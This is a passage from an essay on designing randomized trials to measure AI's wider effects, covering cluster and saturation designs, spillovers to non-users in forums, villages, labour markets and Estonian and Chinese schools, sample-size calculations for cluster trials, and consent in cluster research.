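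People can also move between forums, which biases the trial in the opposite direction, toward exaggerating the harm. If a ban drives members who write with AI into forums that allow it, those forums get worse and the others get better, even if the total number of false posts stays the same.

A platform can reduce some of these problems by grouping users by whom they interact with, as in graph cluster randomization. *Towards Reliable Social A/B Testing* (Min, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the video platform Kuaishou does this. Kuaishou scores each pair of users by how much they interact through follows, likes, comments, shares and messages. An algorithm starts with every user in a separate cluster, then repeatedly moves users to clusters where they have stronger ties, with a penalty for joining very large ones. If a cluster is still too big, the algorithm splits off its least connected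 members.

Min and colleagues suggest that no cluster should hold more than 0.1% to 1% of users. That limit guarantees at least 100 to 1,000 clusters, though on a platform with 300 million users the largest could still contain hundreds of thousands or even millions of people. In a test of a sharing feature, they found much less spillover with these clusters than when they randomized individuals. They use data on users' earlier behaviour to recover some of the precision lost by randomizing clusters.

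This should work better for a rumour that passes between friends than for a video that the platform recommends to everyone, which can reach every cluster in an afternoon. Kuaishou's data also don't show what people say to each other outside the app. Outside researchers usually can't see a platform's network, so Bak-Coleman and colleagues suggest that they recruit connected groups of users, for example by asking participants to bring in their friends.

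### Testing what a community knows

None of these experiments measured whether AI makes a community's shared information more or less accurate. A trial could test this by randomly assigning some question-and-answer forums an AI that replies to every post. After six months, experts who don't know which forums had the AI would grade the accuracy of the top answers to a sample of questions. Researchers would first need to rewrite the answers in a uniform style, because AI text can be easy to recognise.

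The researchers should count correct and false answers separately. Suppose that without AI, members answer 60 of every 100 questions, and 6 of those answers are false. With AI, all 100 questions get an answer, and 8 of the answers are false. The share of false answers falls from 10% to 8%, but their number rises from 6 to 8. Whether readers are better off depends on whether they would have gone to a doctor or to a worse website if they had found no answer. The researchers would therefore also need to survey readers, including those who never use AI.

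Researchers should also check whether different forums make the same mistakes. Suppose a reader looks up a question in two forums that are each wrong 10% of the time, independently. Both are wrong 1% of the time. If both forums then adopt the same AI, which is wrong 8% of the time and makes the same mistakes in each, the reader gets two matching wrong answers 8% of the time. Each forum has become more accurate, but a reader who checks both is eight times as likely to find no correct answer. A trial that scored each forum separately would show the gain in accuracy but miss the increase in shared errors.

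## Regions, labour markets and national rollouts

Some effects of AI spread too widely for a trial in one school or firm to measure. An applicant turned away by one employer may take a job that somebody else would have got, and a government may give the same assistant to every school in the country. Measuring these effects requires randomizing larger areas, but the largest that researchers have randomly assigned to an AI assistant so far seem to be villages.

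### Villages with an AI farm adviser

Abate et al. (2025), in *Improving smallholder agriculture with generative AI*, registered a trial in 600 villages in Nakuru County, Kenya. Three hundred villages chosen by lottery get Farmer.Chat, a chatbot that advises farmers, and the other 300 do not. Half the villages in each group also get a video meant to raise farmers' aspirations. The trial runs until March 2027 and has no results yet.

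The researchers plan to follow about 3,000 farmers, or five per village. In the villages assigned to the chatbot, they help these farmers install it on their phones. If few neighbours use the chatbot, the intervention is close to a small-scale one, even though the lottery chose whole villages.

In April 2026, the researchers added a second lottery that partly solves this problem. Digital Green, which developed Farmer.Chat, will introduce the chatbot to other farmers in 100 of the 300 chatbot villages. In another 100, users will meet to share their experiences, and the last 100 will get nothing extra. Comparing the first and last groups will show whether a user does better or worse when more neighbours have the chatbot. To find harm to non-users, the researchers would also have to survey farmers who never got the chatbot.

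A sister trial in Ethiopia is better placed to measure effects on non-users. Abate et al. (2026), in *Leveraging the Transformational Potential of AI to Empower Small-Scale Farmers in Ethiopia*, divide 317 villages into three groups. In the first, the government's farm advisers learn to use the chatbot. In the second, the advisers also introduce it to farmers, and the third group gets neither. Most farmers in the first group presumably won't use the chatbot themselves, so it will affect them mainly through their advisers. The trial can reliably detect only changes in farm revenue of about 21% or more, so the researchers would probably miss a 10% loss caused by bad advice.

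*AI Advisory, Risk Communication, and Investment under Uncertainty* (Chamberlin, Gebrekidan and Oyinbo, 2026) randomizes 240 villages in northern Nigeria, but farmers in all of them get a chatbot. The trial can show whether explaining the risks of buying fertilizer helps, but not how farmers would do without AI.

Villages may also be too small to show some harms. Cole, Goldberg and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of digital agricultural extension service*, randomized the rollout of a digital advice service among 13,675 rice farmers in India and found a modest rise in yields. If a whole district grows more rice, the price may fall for everyone who sells there.

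In a hypothetical market, a farmer without a chatbot grows 100 sacks of grain and sells them at $20 each, earning $2,000. A chatbot then raises its users' harvests by 5%, and the extra grain lowers the price to $19.40. Users now earn $2,037 and non-users $1,940. A trial comparing villages that sell in this market would show a gain of $97, although users gained only $37 and non-users lost $60. Detecting that loss would require randomizing whole market areas.

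Trials of AI in public services have mostly studied how officials work. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* reports that a chatbot made public benefits caseworkers 40% more accurate on average, based on a randomized trial and a 14-week pilot in Los Angeles. *Experimental Evaluation of the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Building Permit Review* (Díaz and Weintraub, 2026) has six architects in Chile review the same 34 permit applications, with three using AI on each application and three not. No trial seems to have randomly assigned AI assistants to whole districts or regions.

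### Jobs won at other people's expense

The clearest evidence that regional trials can reveal harm to non-participants comes from a French programme that didn't involve AI. It was for graduates, mostly in their mid-twenties, who had gone at least six months without stable work. Private agencies gave each participant a caseworker, who was supposed to meet them weekly and look for suitable vacancies.

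In *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects* (2012), Crépon, Duflo and colleagues used a randomized saturation design in 235 local labour markets, offering help to 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the eligible jobseekers in each. Nearly 30,000 people took part, according to J-PAL, a research network that evaluates social programmes.

After eight months, people who had been offered help were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have a stable job than people in the same areas who hadn't. But the people who weren't offered help were 2.1 points less likely to have one than jobseekers in areas without the programme, so the gain from being offered help was only about 0.4 points. An ordinary trial would have reported a benefit of 2.5 points, nearly all of which came from harm to the comparison group. By twelve months, even the advantage over that group had disappeared.

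Only 35% of those offered help enrolled. If the offer helped only those who enrolled, and displacement hurt everyone in an area equally, enrolling raised a person's chance of a stable job by about 5 percentage points compared with an area without the programme. The other 65% lost 2.1 points, the same as people who weren't offered help.

The estimate of displacement is uncertain. The 2.1-point loss is significant only at the 10% level, and the 1.3-point loss in one type of stable job, fixed-term contracts of more than six months, is not significant. Crépon and colleagues also couldn't detect more displacement in areas where more people were offered help, though they may have had too little data. The evidence is stronger in highly competitive job markets, where J-PAL puts the loss at 7.7 points. The researchers had no data on older and less educated jobseekers, who may also have lost jobs.

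### When everybody gets the same advice

A Danish experiment is closer to AI because a computer gave the advice. In *The Direct and Indirect Effects of Online Job Search Advice*, Altmann, Glenny and colleagues (2023) added a panel to the website that everyone on unemployment benefit in Denmark had to visit at least once a week. About 92,000 people took part. Some saw the number of vacancies in the occupations they had chosen, some saw up to three suggestions for other occupations, and some saw both. The suggestions came from records of which jobs unemployed people from each occupation had recently moved into. A control group saw only general information about the website.

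The share of jobseekers who got advice varied randomly between regions. Where it was below 50%, either kind of advice on its own raised people's working hours and earnings by 8.5–9.5% over the following year. Where it was above 75%, people who got advice did about as well as the control group. Altmann and colleagues think the advised jobseekers were competing with each other, because similar people had received similar suggestions and applied for similar jobs.

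The control group did no worse in regions where more people got advice, and may have done slightly better. The French programme seems to have harmed people who weren't offered help, while the Danish advice mainly harmed other people who received it. A small pilot in Denmark would have made a good case for giving the advice to everyone, but doing so would have removed most of the benefit.

An AI careers adviser could have the same problem if it gives everyone with a similar CV the same three ideas. It could also be designed to spread jobseekers out by giving them different ideas. A trial that randomizes individuals would miss most of the difference between these two designs if few jobseekers in each area took part.

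### Gains that spread to neighbours

Spillovers can also be positive. In *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers*, Egger, Haushofer and colleagues (2022) studied one-off payments of about $1,000 to more than 10,500 poor households in an experiment covering 653 villages in rural Kenya. The payments were worth over 15% of the local economy's annual output. The researchers varied saturation by treating two-thirds of the villages in some groups and one-third in others.

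Local firms and households that got no money also gained substantially, while prices hardly rose. Each dollar paid out added about $2.50 to the local economy. As in the deworming study, comparing recipients with their neighbours would have missed much of this benefit.

AI could have a similar effect if it makes local firms more productive and their owners and staff spend the extra income nearby. But a town's accountants may pay an AI company in another country, and cheaper accounting may benefit clients hundreds of miles away. The benefits would then spread further than they did in Kenya, and a regional trial would not measure many of them.

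### A regional trial of AI and jobs

The town-by-town trial suggested earlier, in which none, half or all of the firms in each town would receive an offer, could also test whether AI reduces the number of jobs or only changes who gets them. Researchers would offer the firms AI subscriptions as well as training, and use government records to track the towns' residents as well as the firms.

Suppose firms in a typical town employ 100 junior clerks. When half the firms get AI, their junior jobs fall from 50 to 40. What happens at the other firms determines how many jobs the town loses. (These numbers are invented.)

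| What happens at firms without AI | Junior jobs with AI | Junior jobs without AI | Loss a firm-level trial would report | The town's true loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40 | 50 | 10 | 10 |
| They lose customers and cut jobs | 40 | 46 | 6 | 14 |
| They expand by hiring people the AI firms turned away | 40 | 54 | 14 | 6 |

A firm-level trial ranks the second and third rows in the wrong order, showing the smallest loss where the true loss is largest. Towns where no firm was offered AI would still have 100 junior jobs, so comparing whole towns gives the right answer in every row. Tracking residents as well as jobs would show whether a clerk who wasn't hired found other work, moved away or stayed unemployed.

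The difference in AI use between towns might be small, because many firms in the towns without an offer would buy AI anyway and many firms with an offer would ignore it. The French researchers had 235 labour markets and still got an uncertain estimate when only about a third of people took up the offer. A regional trial would also miss changes that affect the whole country, such as a university closing its accounting course or a national employer cutting its graduate scheme.

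### Estonia gives AI to all its schools

A government that already plans to introduce an assistant in stages can choose the order by lottery. Estonia had a chance to do this with AI Leap, a national programme that gives upper secondary students a version of ChatGPT designed to ask questions instead of supplying finished answers.

Apolitical's *AI Leap*, a case study written with help from AI, reports that the pilot year covered all 154 upper secondary schools, with about 20,000 students in grades 10 and 11. Teachers got ordinary AI tools in August 2025. Students had to wait until late January 2026, after parliament changed the law to allow AI in formal teaching.

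Estonia's government didn't use a lottery to set the order of the rollout. Estonia.ee describes a plan to start with grades 10 and 11, then add vocational schools and new 10th-graders in September 2026. In November 2026, Eurydice, a European education network, reported that the programme was expanding across general and vocational education. The government wanted every student to have the same access from the start, whichever school they attended.

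The programme could have chosen 77 schools by lottery to get the app in January, given it to the other 77 in September, and tested all the students in June. Because the pilot didn't cover 12th-graders, comparing them across the two sets of schools would have measured the app's effect on students who didn't have it but shared a building and teachers with those who did. The expansion to vocational schools could also have been done by lottery.

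Even so, a lottery among schools would mostly have tested what happens when a minority of students add a guided chatbot to the ones they already use. Between 64% and 90% of Estonian students already used commercial tools such as ChatGPT for schoolwork, so students in the comparison schools would have been using AI too. By March 2026, 7,700 students had activated accounts on the official app. Just under half of those, or fewer than one in five of the students covered, used it each week.

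The University of Tartu is running a large randomized trial with Stanford University and OpenAI, which helped build the app. According to OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026), the research involves nearly 20,000 students aged 16 to 18 over several months. The researchers are studying chat logs, test results, motivation and persistence. Apolitical expected findings by the end of 2026.

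Neither OpenAI nor Apolitical specifies what the lottery assigns. If it assigns different versions of the app to students in the same schools, the trial could show which version teaches better but could not detect harm that affects a whole school.

### A ban and some outages

Without randomization, researchers can look for an event that changed access to AI for some people and not others. In spring 2023, for example, OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks after the country's privacy regulator objected to how the company handled personal data.

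Economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky studied Italy's ban on ChatGPT by comparing the hourly output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries on GitHub, a code-sharing site. Italian programmers' output fell by about half in the first two working days of the ban and then recovered. Use of tools for bypassing internet blocks also rose.

The main difficulty is that many people probably evaded the ban, so the recovery could mean either that programmers coped well without ChatGPT or that they had found a way to keep using it. Italy is also a single cluster, so any other event there in the same two days could have contributed to the fall. The result is consistent with the trial by Zhao and colleagues, in which about a fifth of people paid to avoid AI broke the rule. We can learn little from it about long-term dependence, because ChatGPT had been available for only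 four months.

Italy's four-week ban had one advantage over trials that pay individuals to quit, because friends and colleagues lost access at the same time. Researchers could use those four weeks to check whether Italians asked each other more questions on public forums than people in neighbouring countries did. If some people evaded the ban, any increase would look smaller.

Outages happen more often and leave less time for people to adapt. Qiang Cheng, Pengkai Lin and Yue Zhao found that trading in American shares was lower during ChatGPT outages than at other times, which suggests that some investors were relying on the chatbot. Outages may be more likely when demand is unusually high, and busy hours may differ from quiet ones in other ways, which could bias the comparison. Many users can also now switch to another chatbot within seconds. Like other short breaks from AI, outages are better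 suited to studying immediate reliance than lost skills.

### Danish workers with and without chatbots

Denmark has some of the best data on whether chatbots affect pay. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) linked large surveys of chatbot use to government records of earnings and working hours. They compared changes in these outcomes between workers who had adopted chatbots and workers who hadn't, and did the same for workplaces. They found no effect on earnings or hours, and ruled out effects larger than 2% two years after ChatGPT's launch. An earlier version, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, reports the same result for heavy users, early adopters and early-career jobs.

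People choose whether to use a chatbot, so users' careers might have differed from non-users' even without it. Spillovers are a bigger problem, though, for measuring harm to others. For example, two translators could each earn $50,000, with only one using AI. If clients learn that AI makes translation cheaper and cut the rates they pay all translators by 10%, both will earn $45,000, and a comparison between them will find no effect. The Danish comparisons could likewise miss a loss of junior jobs that affected adopting and non-adopting workplaces equally.

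The Danish results conflict less with the workplace trials than they might seem to. In the Copilot experiment, workers saved over an hour a week on email, but employers don't have to pay them more for that. In the startup trial, firms that learned to reorganize around AI had much higher revenue, but their demand for labour didn't change. The Danish study also covers only the first two years after ChatGPT's launch, and AI has become far more capable since.

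Comparing whole occupations would detect the translators' loss. In *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings*, Chen, Kane and colleagues (2025) compared American occupations more and less exposed to language models and found that earnings rose in the highly exposed ones after ChatGPT's release.

Average earnings can rise even when jobs are lost. Suppose an occupation has eight senior workers each earning $80,000 and two juniors each earning $40,000, so the average is $72,000. If employers stop hiring juniors, the average rises to $80,000 although nobody has had a pay rise.

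Exposed occupations also differ from others in ways unrelated to AI. Working from home is more common in them, and Goldschlag, in *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI*, mentions research suggesting that this may explain some of the job losses that people attribute to AI. He also notes that studies using the same American household survey have reached different conclusions. That survey covers more than 65,000 households each month but is too small to follow, for example, programmers aged 22 to 25.

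Measuring who uses AI is hard. When the US Census Bureau broadened a survey question from AI used in producing goods and services to AI used in any business function, the share of firms reporting AI use rose from 10% to 17%. A study that counts many users as non-users will tend to underestimate the effects of AI. In a regional lottery, researchers would know which towns were offered AI, so they would not have to rely on survey answers.

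### Chinese students who started using AI at different times

*The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026), mentioned earlier, has the most striking results of any of these substitutes. It followed 26,811 secondary-school students in one Chinese county for up to 30 months, as the share using AI rose from almost none in 2022 to about 80% by June 2025. For each group of students who started using AI in the same month, the study compared the change in their scores with the change among students who never used it. Scores on monthly exams fell within months, while the full loss on entrance exams took about two years to appear.

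After about six months, AI users scored 18% higher on homework and finished each assignment in 45 minutes instead of 64. On monthly exams without AI, their scores fell by 20%. Students who had used AI for at least two years did 24% worse on the high-school entrance exam and 18% worse on the university entrance exam, though these estimates are less certain because students take those exams rarely.

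The main threat to this result is that students chose when to start using AI. A boy who loses interest in school might start copying homework from a chatbot and also do badly in exams. Strömberg and colleagues reply that scores almost never fall this far without AI. Only five students had a drop of more than 20% over six months while not using it. If boredom or illness caused such drops, there should have been many more in 2022 and 2023, when few students had AI. Such problems are therefore unlikely to explain the whole loss, though they may explain some of it. Students also had to remember when they started, but mistaken dates would mainly make the timing of the loss less precise.

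The results agree well with the 17% exam loss from the ordinary chatbot in the Turkish trial, but are very different from the gains in Tennessee and Sierra Leone, where teachers supervised the sessions and the assistants gave hints or asked questions. About 81% of the Chinese users finished their homework faster than the fastest non-users, which suggests that AI was doing it for them. Users who spent as long on homework as non-users lost little, but they chose to work that way, so their smaller loss may partly reflect the kind of students they were.

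The exam scores of classmates who never used AI stayed close to the earlier average, and Strömberg and colleagues found no significant link between a non-user's scores and the share of classmates or schoolmates using AI. This is some evidence against large spillovers within classes. But that share was not randomized, and the test cannot detect a change that affected all students in the county equally. Teachers, who write the monthly exams, may also have made them easier as scores fell, which would hide a loss among non-users.

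Non-users may even have gained in one respect, because the entrance exams decide who gets the limited places at the better high schools and universities. If AI lowers its users' scores, some of the places they would have won presumably go to students who did their own homework.

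## How large a trial must be

The precision of a cluster trial depends mainly on the number of clusters, which is why the Maryland trial, with 2,379 students but only 30 instructors, gave such an uncertain estimate. Researchers can calculate roughly how many clusters they need before they start, and for measuring harm to non-users the number is usually discouragingly large.

### From one class to a whole trial

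Suppose a pupil's test score is the sum of a part shared by the whole class, such as the effect of a good teacher, and a part specific to the pupil. If scores are measured in standard deviations, their total variance is 1. The shared part has variance ρ, the intracluster correlation, and the pupil's own part has variance 1 − ρ.

When researchers average the scores of m pupils in a class, the individual parts tend to cancel out, but the common part stays. The variance of the class average is therefore ρ + (1 − ρ)/m, compared with 1/m for m unrelated pupils. The ratio of the two is 1 + (m − 1)ρ, which statisticians call the design effect. It is the factor by which clustering increases the number of people a trial needs. With 30 pupils per class and ρ = 0.2, the design effect is 6.8, so 1,440 pupils in 48 classes provide about as much information as 212 unrelated pupils.

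If a lottery splits J classes evenly, each arm's average has the variance of one class average divided by J/2. The variance of the difference between the arms is the sum of the two, and its square root is the standard error. An estimate normally counts as statistically significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. To have an 80% chance of that, the true effect must be another 0.84 standard errors away, or 2.8 in all. This gives the minimum detectable effect in SD:

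2.8 × √[(4/J)(ρ + (1 − ρ)/m)]

For 48 classes of 30 with ρ = 0.2, the result is 0.38 SD. Adding pupils to each class hardly improves it:

| Classes | Pupils per class | Total pupils | Minimum detectable effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 30 | 1,440 | 0.38 SD |
| 48 | 60 | 2,880 | 0.37 SD |
| 96 | 15 | 1,440 | 0.29 SD |
| 96 | 30 | 2,880 | 0.27 SD |

With 48 classes, the trial could not reliably detect an effect below 0.36 SD, however many pupils each class had, because the differences between classes would remain.

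*A randomised controlled trial evaluating the Guide Cymru mental health literacy intervention* explains that 350 pupils would have been enough for this Welsh trial to detect an effect of 0.30 SD without clustering. With 150 pupils per school and a correlation of 0.10, the design effect was 16, which implies a required sample of 5,600 pupils in about 37 schools. Only 1,926 pupils in 29 schools took part. That is about a third of the required pupils, but by the formula the minimum detectable effect rose only to 0.35 SD, because the trial still had most of the planned schools.

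### What baseline scores and matched pairs add

Testing pupils before the trial lets researchers adjust for differences that already existed. If baseline scores explain a share R² of the variation in final scores, both between and within classes, the minimum detectable effect is multiplied by √(1 − R²).

The registration of the Tennessee trial, *Artificial Intelligence in Remedial Education* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026), reports 56 clusters with about 46 observations each, an intracluster correlation of 0.095 and an R² of 0.58. With these values, the formula gives a minimum detectable effect of 0.25 SD without baseline scores and 0.16 SD with them. The second figure matches the one in the registration. Without baseline scores, the trial would have needed more than twice as many clusters to detect an effect of 0.16 SD.

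Baseline scores helped less in Sierra Leone. Google & Fab AI report a standard error of 0.137 without them, which happens to match the formula's result for 48 classes of 30 with ρ = 0.2. Adjusting for baseline scores reduced the standard error to 0.115, as if the scores had removed about 30% of the variance. It also raised the estimate from 0.216 SD to 0.258, because the Gemini classes had started slightly behind. The 95% confidence interval of 0.027 to 0.488 extends about two standard errors either side of 0.258.

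A standard error of 0.115 implies a minimum detectable effect of 0.32 SD. If the true effect was 0.258, the trial had only about a 60% chance of detecting it. An estimate had to be at least 0.23 SD to be significant, so if the true effect was 0.15, the trial could reach significance only by overestimating it. This is a reason to expect a somewhat smaller gain in a repeat of the trial.

Researchers can also pair similar clusters and randomize within each pair. If the common parts of paired classes correlate at 0.5, pairing removes half of the variation between classes, and the 0.38 SD for 48 classes falls to 0.29. Pairing on something that doesn't predict the outcome doesn't improve precision, and it makes the standard error estimate less reliable, because ten pairs give only ten differences to estimate it from instead of twenty cluster averages. If one school withdraws, its partner may also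 become unusable. Groups of four avoid most of these problems.

### Guessing the correlation

Researchers have to guess ρ before the trial starts, usually from earlier trials. The Tennessee figure of 0.095 may be too low for ordinary classes, because the pupils had all fallen behind in maths and so were probably more alike from school to school. *Patterns of intra-cluster correlation coefficients in school-based cluster randomised controlled trials* (Parker, Nunns and colleagues, 2025) would be a better source for trials of loneliness or dependence, since it analysed five British trials with social and emotional outcomes.

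The Maryland trial had 30 instructors with 79 students each, so its minimum detectable effect is 0.33 SD if the correlation is 0.095 and 0.47 SD if it is 0.2. The published P value suggests that the true correlation was nearer 0.2, which makes sense when instructors award the grades. Either way, the trial was too small to detect a loss of 0.29 SD reliably.

Universities can add clusters by running a trial for several terms. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) started with 15 courses in spring 2025 and had 47, taught by 42 instructors, by spring 2026. With 47 courses, the minimum detectable effect before adjusting for baseline scores is at least 0.25 SD if the correlation within courses is 0.095, or 0.37 SD if it is 0.2, no matter how many students enroll.

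The Bradford trial of social media limits has a similar number of clusters, with a target of 4,500 pupils in 30 to 36 year groups. Its entry in the ISRCTN registry doesn't give an assumed correlation or a target effect size. Because the lottery takes place within schools, the relevant correlation depends on how much anxiety differs between year groups in the same school, which is probably not much. If the correlation is 0.02, the trial could detect an effect of about 0.16 SD, or 0.11 SD after adjusting for baseline anxiety if that explains half the variation. If the correlation is 0.10, the smallest detectable effect without that adjustment is more than 0.3 SD. The two-week break from AI described earlier reduced loneliness by about 0.1 SD, and the Bradford trial could easily miss an effect of that size on anxiety.

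### When the control group already uses AI

All these figures assume that everyone in one arm uses AI and nobody in the other does, or that researchers care only about the effect of offering AI. In mid-2025, about 80% of the students in the Chinese study used AI, and Strömberg and colleagues cite a survey in which 84% of American high school students said they had used it for schoolwork that year. The shares are probably higher now.

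Suppose 80% of control pupils use AI and a school programme raises the share to 95%. If AI lowers each user's score by 0.3 SD, the 15-point difference in use produces a difference between the arms of 0.15 × 0.3, or 0.045 SD. The number of clusters a trial needs is proportional to one over the square of the effect, so this trial needs 1/0.15², or about 44 times as many clusters as one in which all treatment pupils and no control pupils use AI. If 50 schools would be enough for that trial, this one needs about 2,200. If the control share is instead the American figure of 84%, the trial needs about 83 times as many clusters.

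Low uptake in the treated group, as in Maryland, dilutes the difference in the same way.

The calculation treats AI use as all or nothing, so the 15 points could understate the effect of a programme that turns occasional users into daily ones. But where most pupils already use AI, blocking it creates a much larger difference in use between the arms than providing it does. If a block cuts use from 80% to 20%, the multiple falls from 44 to about 3.

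### Rare harms

For a yes-or-no outcome with probability p, the variance is p(1 − p). To detect a change from p₁ to p₂, a trial without clustering needs this many patients in each arm:

7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 7.84 is 2.8 squared. The Kenyan trial's target was a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%. Agweyu and colleagues assumed a design effect of 1.5 and allowed for losing touch with 10% of patients. On those assumptions the formula gives about 7,700 patients, and they aimed for 9,000.

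A fall from 2.0% to 1.7% is less than a third as large, and detecting it requires about 63,000 patients before allowing for clustering and 105,000 after both allowances. Detecting a rise from 2.0% to 2.3% requires more patients, about 122,000 after both allowances, because variance increases with the failure rate.

Agweyu and colleagues write that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a difference in rarer events, namely hospitalization and death. Two independent academics calculated that figure during the trial, and the organizers decided not to extend recruitment. Hospitalization or death occurred in 0.4% of control patients and 0.3% of the others. The formula gives a similar figure for detecting a difference of that size, about 109,000 patients even without clustering.

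The number of clinicians also limits what a trial can detect. A design effect of 1.5 with 90 patients per clinical officer implies a correlation of about 0.006 between the outcomes of patients who see the same officer. With 1,000 patients per officer, the same correlation would raise the design effect to almost 7. The trial had 103 officers. To detect the fall from 2.0% to 1.7%, researchers would need about 1,170 officers with 90 patients each, and with fewer than about 356 officers, no number of patients would be enough.

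### Harm to non-users

Spillovers are harder to detect than effects on users, even in a trial designed to measure both. Suppose a lottery divides 48 classes of 30 into three groups of 16, in which no pupils, half the pupils or all the pupils get an assistant. With ρ = 0.2 and no baseline scores, the minimum detectable effects are:

| Effect | Who is compared | Minimum detectable effect |
|---|---|---|
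| Direct | Users with non-users in half-access classes | 0.23 SD |
| Overall | Full-access classes with no-AI classes | 0.47 SD |
| Indirect | Non-users in half-access classes with pupils in no-AI classes | 0.48 SD |

The direct effect is easiest to detect because users and non-users share a class, so class-wide influences on their scores cancel out. Measuring the indirect effect means comparing different classes, and only 32 of the 48 classes contribute to that comparison. Researchers could therefore find that users are ahead of their classmates and miss a larger loss among those classmates. To detect an indirect effect of 0.1 SD, they would need about 750 classes in the two groups they compare.

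The test for spillovers in Tennessee had a standard error of 3.1 percentile ranks, which implies a minimum detectable effect of 8.7 ranks, or about 0.37 SD. The program itself raised scores by 1.3 ranks a term, so the test could easily have missed a spillover of that size.

### False alarms from too few clusters

Small trials can also produce false positives. The worst mistake is to analyse a cluster trial as if the lottery had assigned individuals. With 30 pupils per class and ρ = 0.2, the true standard error is 2.6 times the one the researcher calculates. If the assistant has no effect, about 45% of trials analysed this way will show a statistically significant effect.

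The usual remedy is a cluster-robust standard error, which the researcher estimates from how much the clusters differ. With few clusters, this estimate is unreliable and tends to be too small. Even in a simple comparison of school averages, applying the usual threshold of 1.96 to six schools raises the rate of false positives from 5% to 12%.

Google & Fab AI report a loss of 0.078 SD in the 16 grade 7 classes in Sierra Leone and mark it as significant, but their standard error of 0.037 is almost certainly too small. The standard error for all 48 classes was 0.115, so for a third of the classes it should be about 0.2. Even randomizing individual pupils within those classes would probably have given a standard error of 0.06 or 0.07.

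One solution is the wild cluster bootstrap. The researcher first fits a model in which the assistant has no effect, then records each pupil's deviation from the predicted score. For each class, the computer has a 50% chance of reversing the sign of every pupil's deviation. Adding the deviations back to the predictions creates artificial data in which classmates still resemble each other but the assistant has no effect. The computer repeats this perhaps 999 times and calculates the test statistic each time. The P value is the share of these statistics at least as extreme as the one from the real data. Oreopoulos and Low planned this as a check on their main result. The method can still fail when only a few clusters get the treatment.

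A randomization test instead starts from the assumption that the assistant affects nobody, so every pupil would have scored the same under any draw. The researcher can then calculate the difference between the arms for every possible draw and see how unusual the real one is. The test works with any number of clusters, but the number of possible draws limits how small the P value can be. Six schools split three and three allow only 20 draws, so the smallest possible two-sided P value is 0.10, and no effect, however large, can be significant at the 5% level. Eight schools split four and four allow 70 draws and a P value as low as 0.03. A small P value is evidence that the assistant affected somebody, but it doesn't show whether that person was a user.

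Both methods make false alarms less likely, but neither can make up for the information that a small trial lacks.

### A budget for a trial of deskilling

Suppose researchers want to know whether using chatbots for homework makes 14-year-olds worse at maths when they work without one. Most pupils already use AI, so the researchers try to take it away. For one school year, half the schools run supervised homework sessions and ask pupils to install an app that blocks chatbots. The other schools carry on as usual. At the end of the year, all the pupils sit a maths test without AI.

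The researchers first need a plausible effect size. In China, the loss on monthly exams reached 1.4 SD within six months, or roughly 0.7 SD when measured against the spread of scores in a single subject. Because students there chose whether to use AI, and a year off may not undo earlier losses, the researchers assume a smaller effect of 0.3 SD. They also assume that the programme cuts the share of pupils using AI from 84% to 34%. With this 50-point gap, the expected difference between the arms is 0.15 SD.

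They test 60 pupils per school and assume a correlation of 0.2. They expect baseline scores to explain half the variation, somewhat less than in Tennessee. Some pupils will miss the final test. In *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026), a trial in GCSE science, 929 pupils took the first test and only 644 took the last, a loss of 31%. Each row of the budget adds one assumption to the row above:

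| Assumption | Schools needed |
|---|---|
| Full separation, no baseline scores | 76 |
| Only 50 points of AI use separate the arms | 298 |
| Baseline scores explain half the variation | 150 |
| 30% of pupils miss the final test | 154 |
| One school in ten withdraws | 172 |

A trial that loses 30% of its pupils needs only four more schools, because the remaining pupils in each school still show how that school did. Dropout could do more damage by biasing the result. In the science trial, 33% of the control group dropped out, compared with 28% of the pupils with the AI tutor, and the pupils who leave may be the ones who are struggling.

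If the correlation were 0.1, the total would fall from 172 schools to 96. If the block failed to the point that chatbot use differed by only 15 percentage points between the arms, about 1,700 schools would have to complete the trial. A pilot in a few schools to check that pupils stop using chatbots would therefore be worth its cost. Recruitment could also be slow. The Welsh researchers invited all 205 public secondary schools in Wales and ended up with 29, partly because of the pandemic. At that rate, recruiting 172 schools would take about 1,200 invitations.

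Like other plain cluster trials, this one can't separate harm to users from harm to their classmates. To separate the two, the researchers could add a third group of schools, choose half the pupils there by lottery for the programme, and compare the unselected pupils with pupils in the control schools. If the effect on the unselected pupils is 0.1 SD, the whole trial needs about 455 schools, slightly more than the 400 in the Dominican trial. But use among their classmates would fall by only about 25 points on average, so 0.05 SD is a more realistic guess, and detecting an effect that small would take more than 1,400 schools.

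## Consent and other ethical limits

A pupil whose class gets an AI assistant has less choice than a patient who can avoid a trial drug by refusing to join the trial. She can refuse to use the assistant, but her teacher may still rewrite the homework and her classmates may still ask fewer questions aloud. Spillovers may also harm people outside the class who weren't invited to take part.

The best-known guidance on this problem is the *Ottawa Statement on the Ethical Design and Conduct of Cluster Randomized Trials*, in which a panel of 19 experts made 15 recommendations for health research. Weijer, Grimshaw and colleagues (2012) reject the idea that researchers can avoid asking for consent by randomizing groups instead of individuals. They also think that an ethics committee should review cluster trials outside health care, including those in schools.

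### Who counts as a participant

Weijer and colleagues count someone as a research participant if she meets any of four conditions: she is meant to receive the intervention, the intervention directly targets her surroundings, researchers interact with her to collect data about her, or researchers obtain private information that identifies her. People in the control arm are also participants if their counterparts in the treated arm are.

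In a trial that gives an AI assistant to half a class, the users and the classmates who take the researchers' tests are all participants. Other people can be affected too, such as a friend at another school who loses a study partner or, in a trial with firms, an applicant who isn't hired because the firm uses AI. They become participants only if researchers contact them or obtain identifiable records about them. Researchers who measure spillovers therefore need consent from more people than those who don't, even if both trials do the same harm. They can reduce that number by using anonymized records, such as a district's test scores, because the people in those records don't count as participants.

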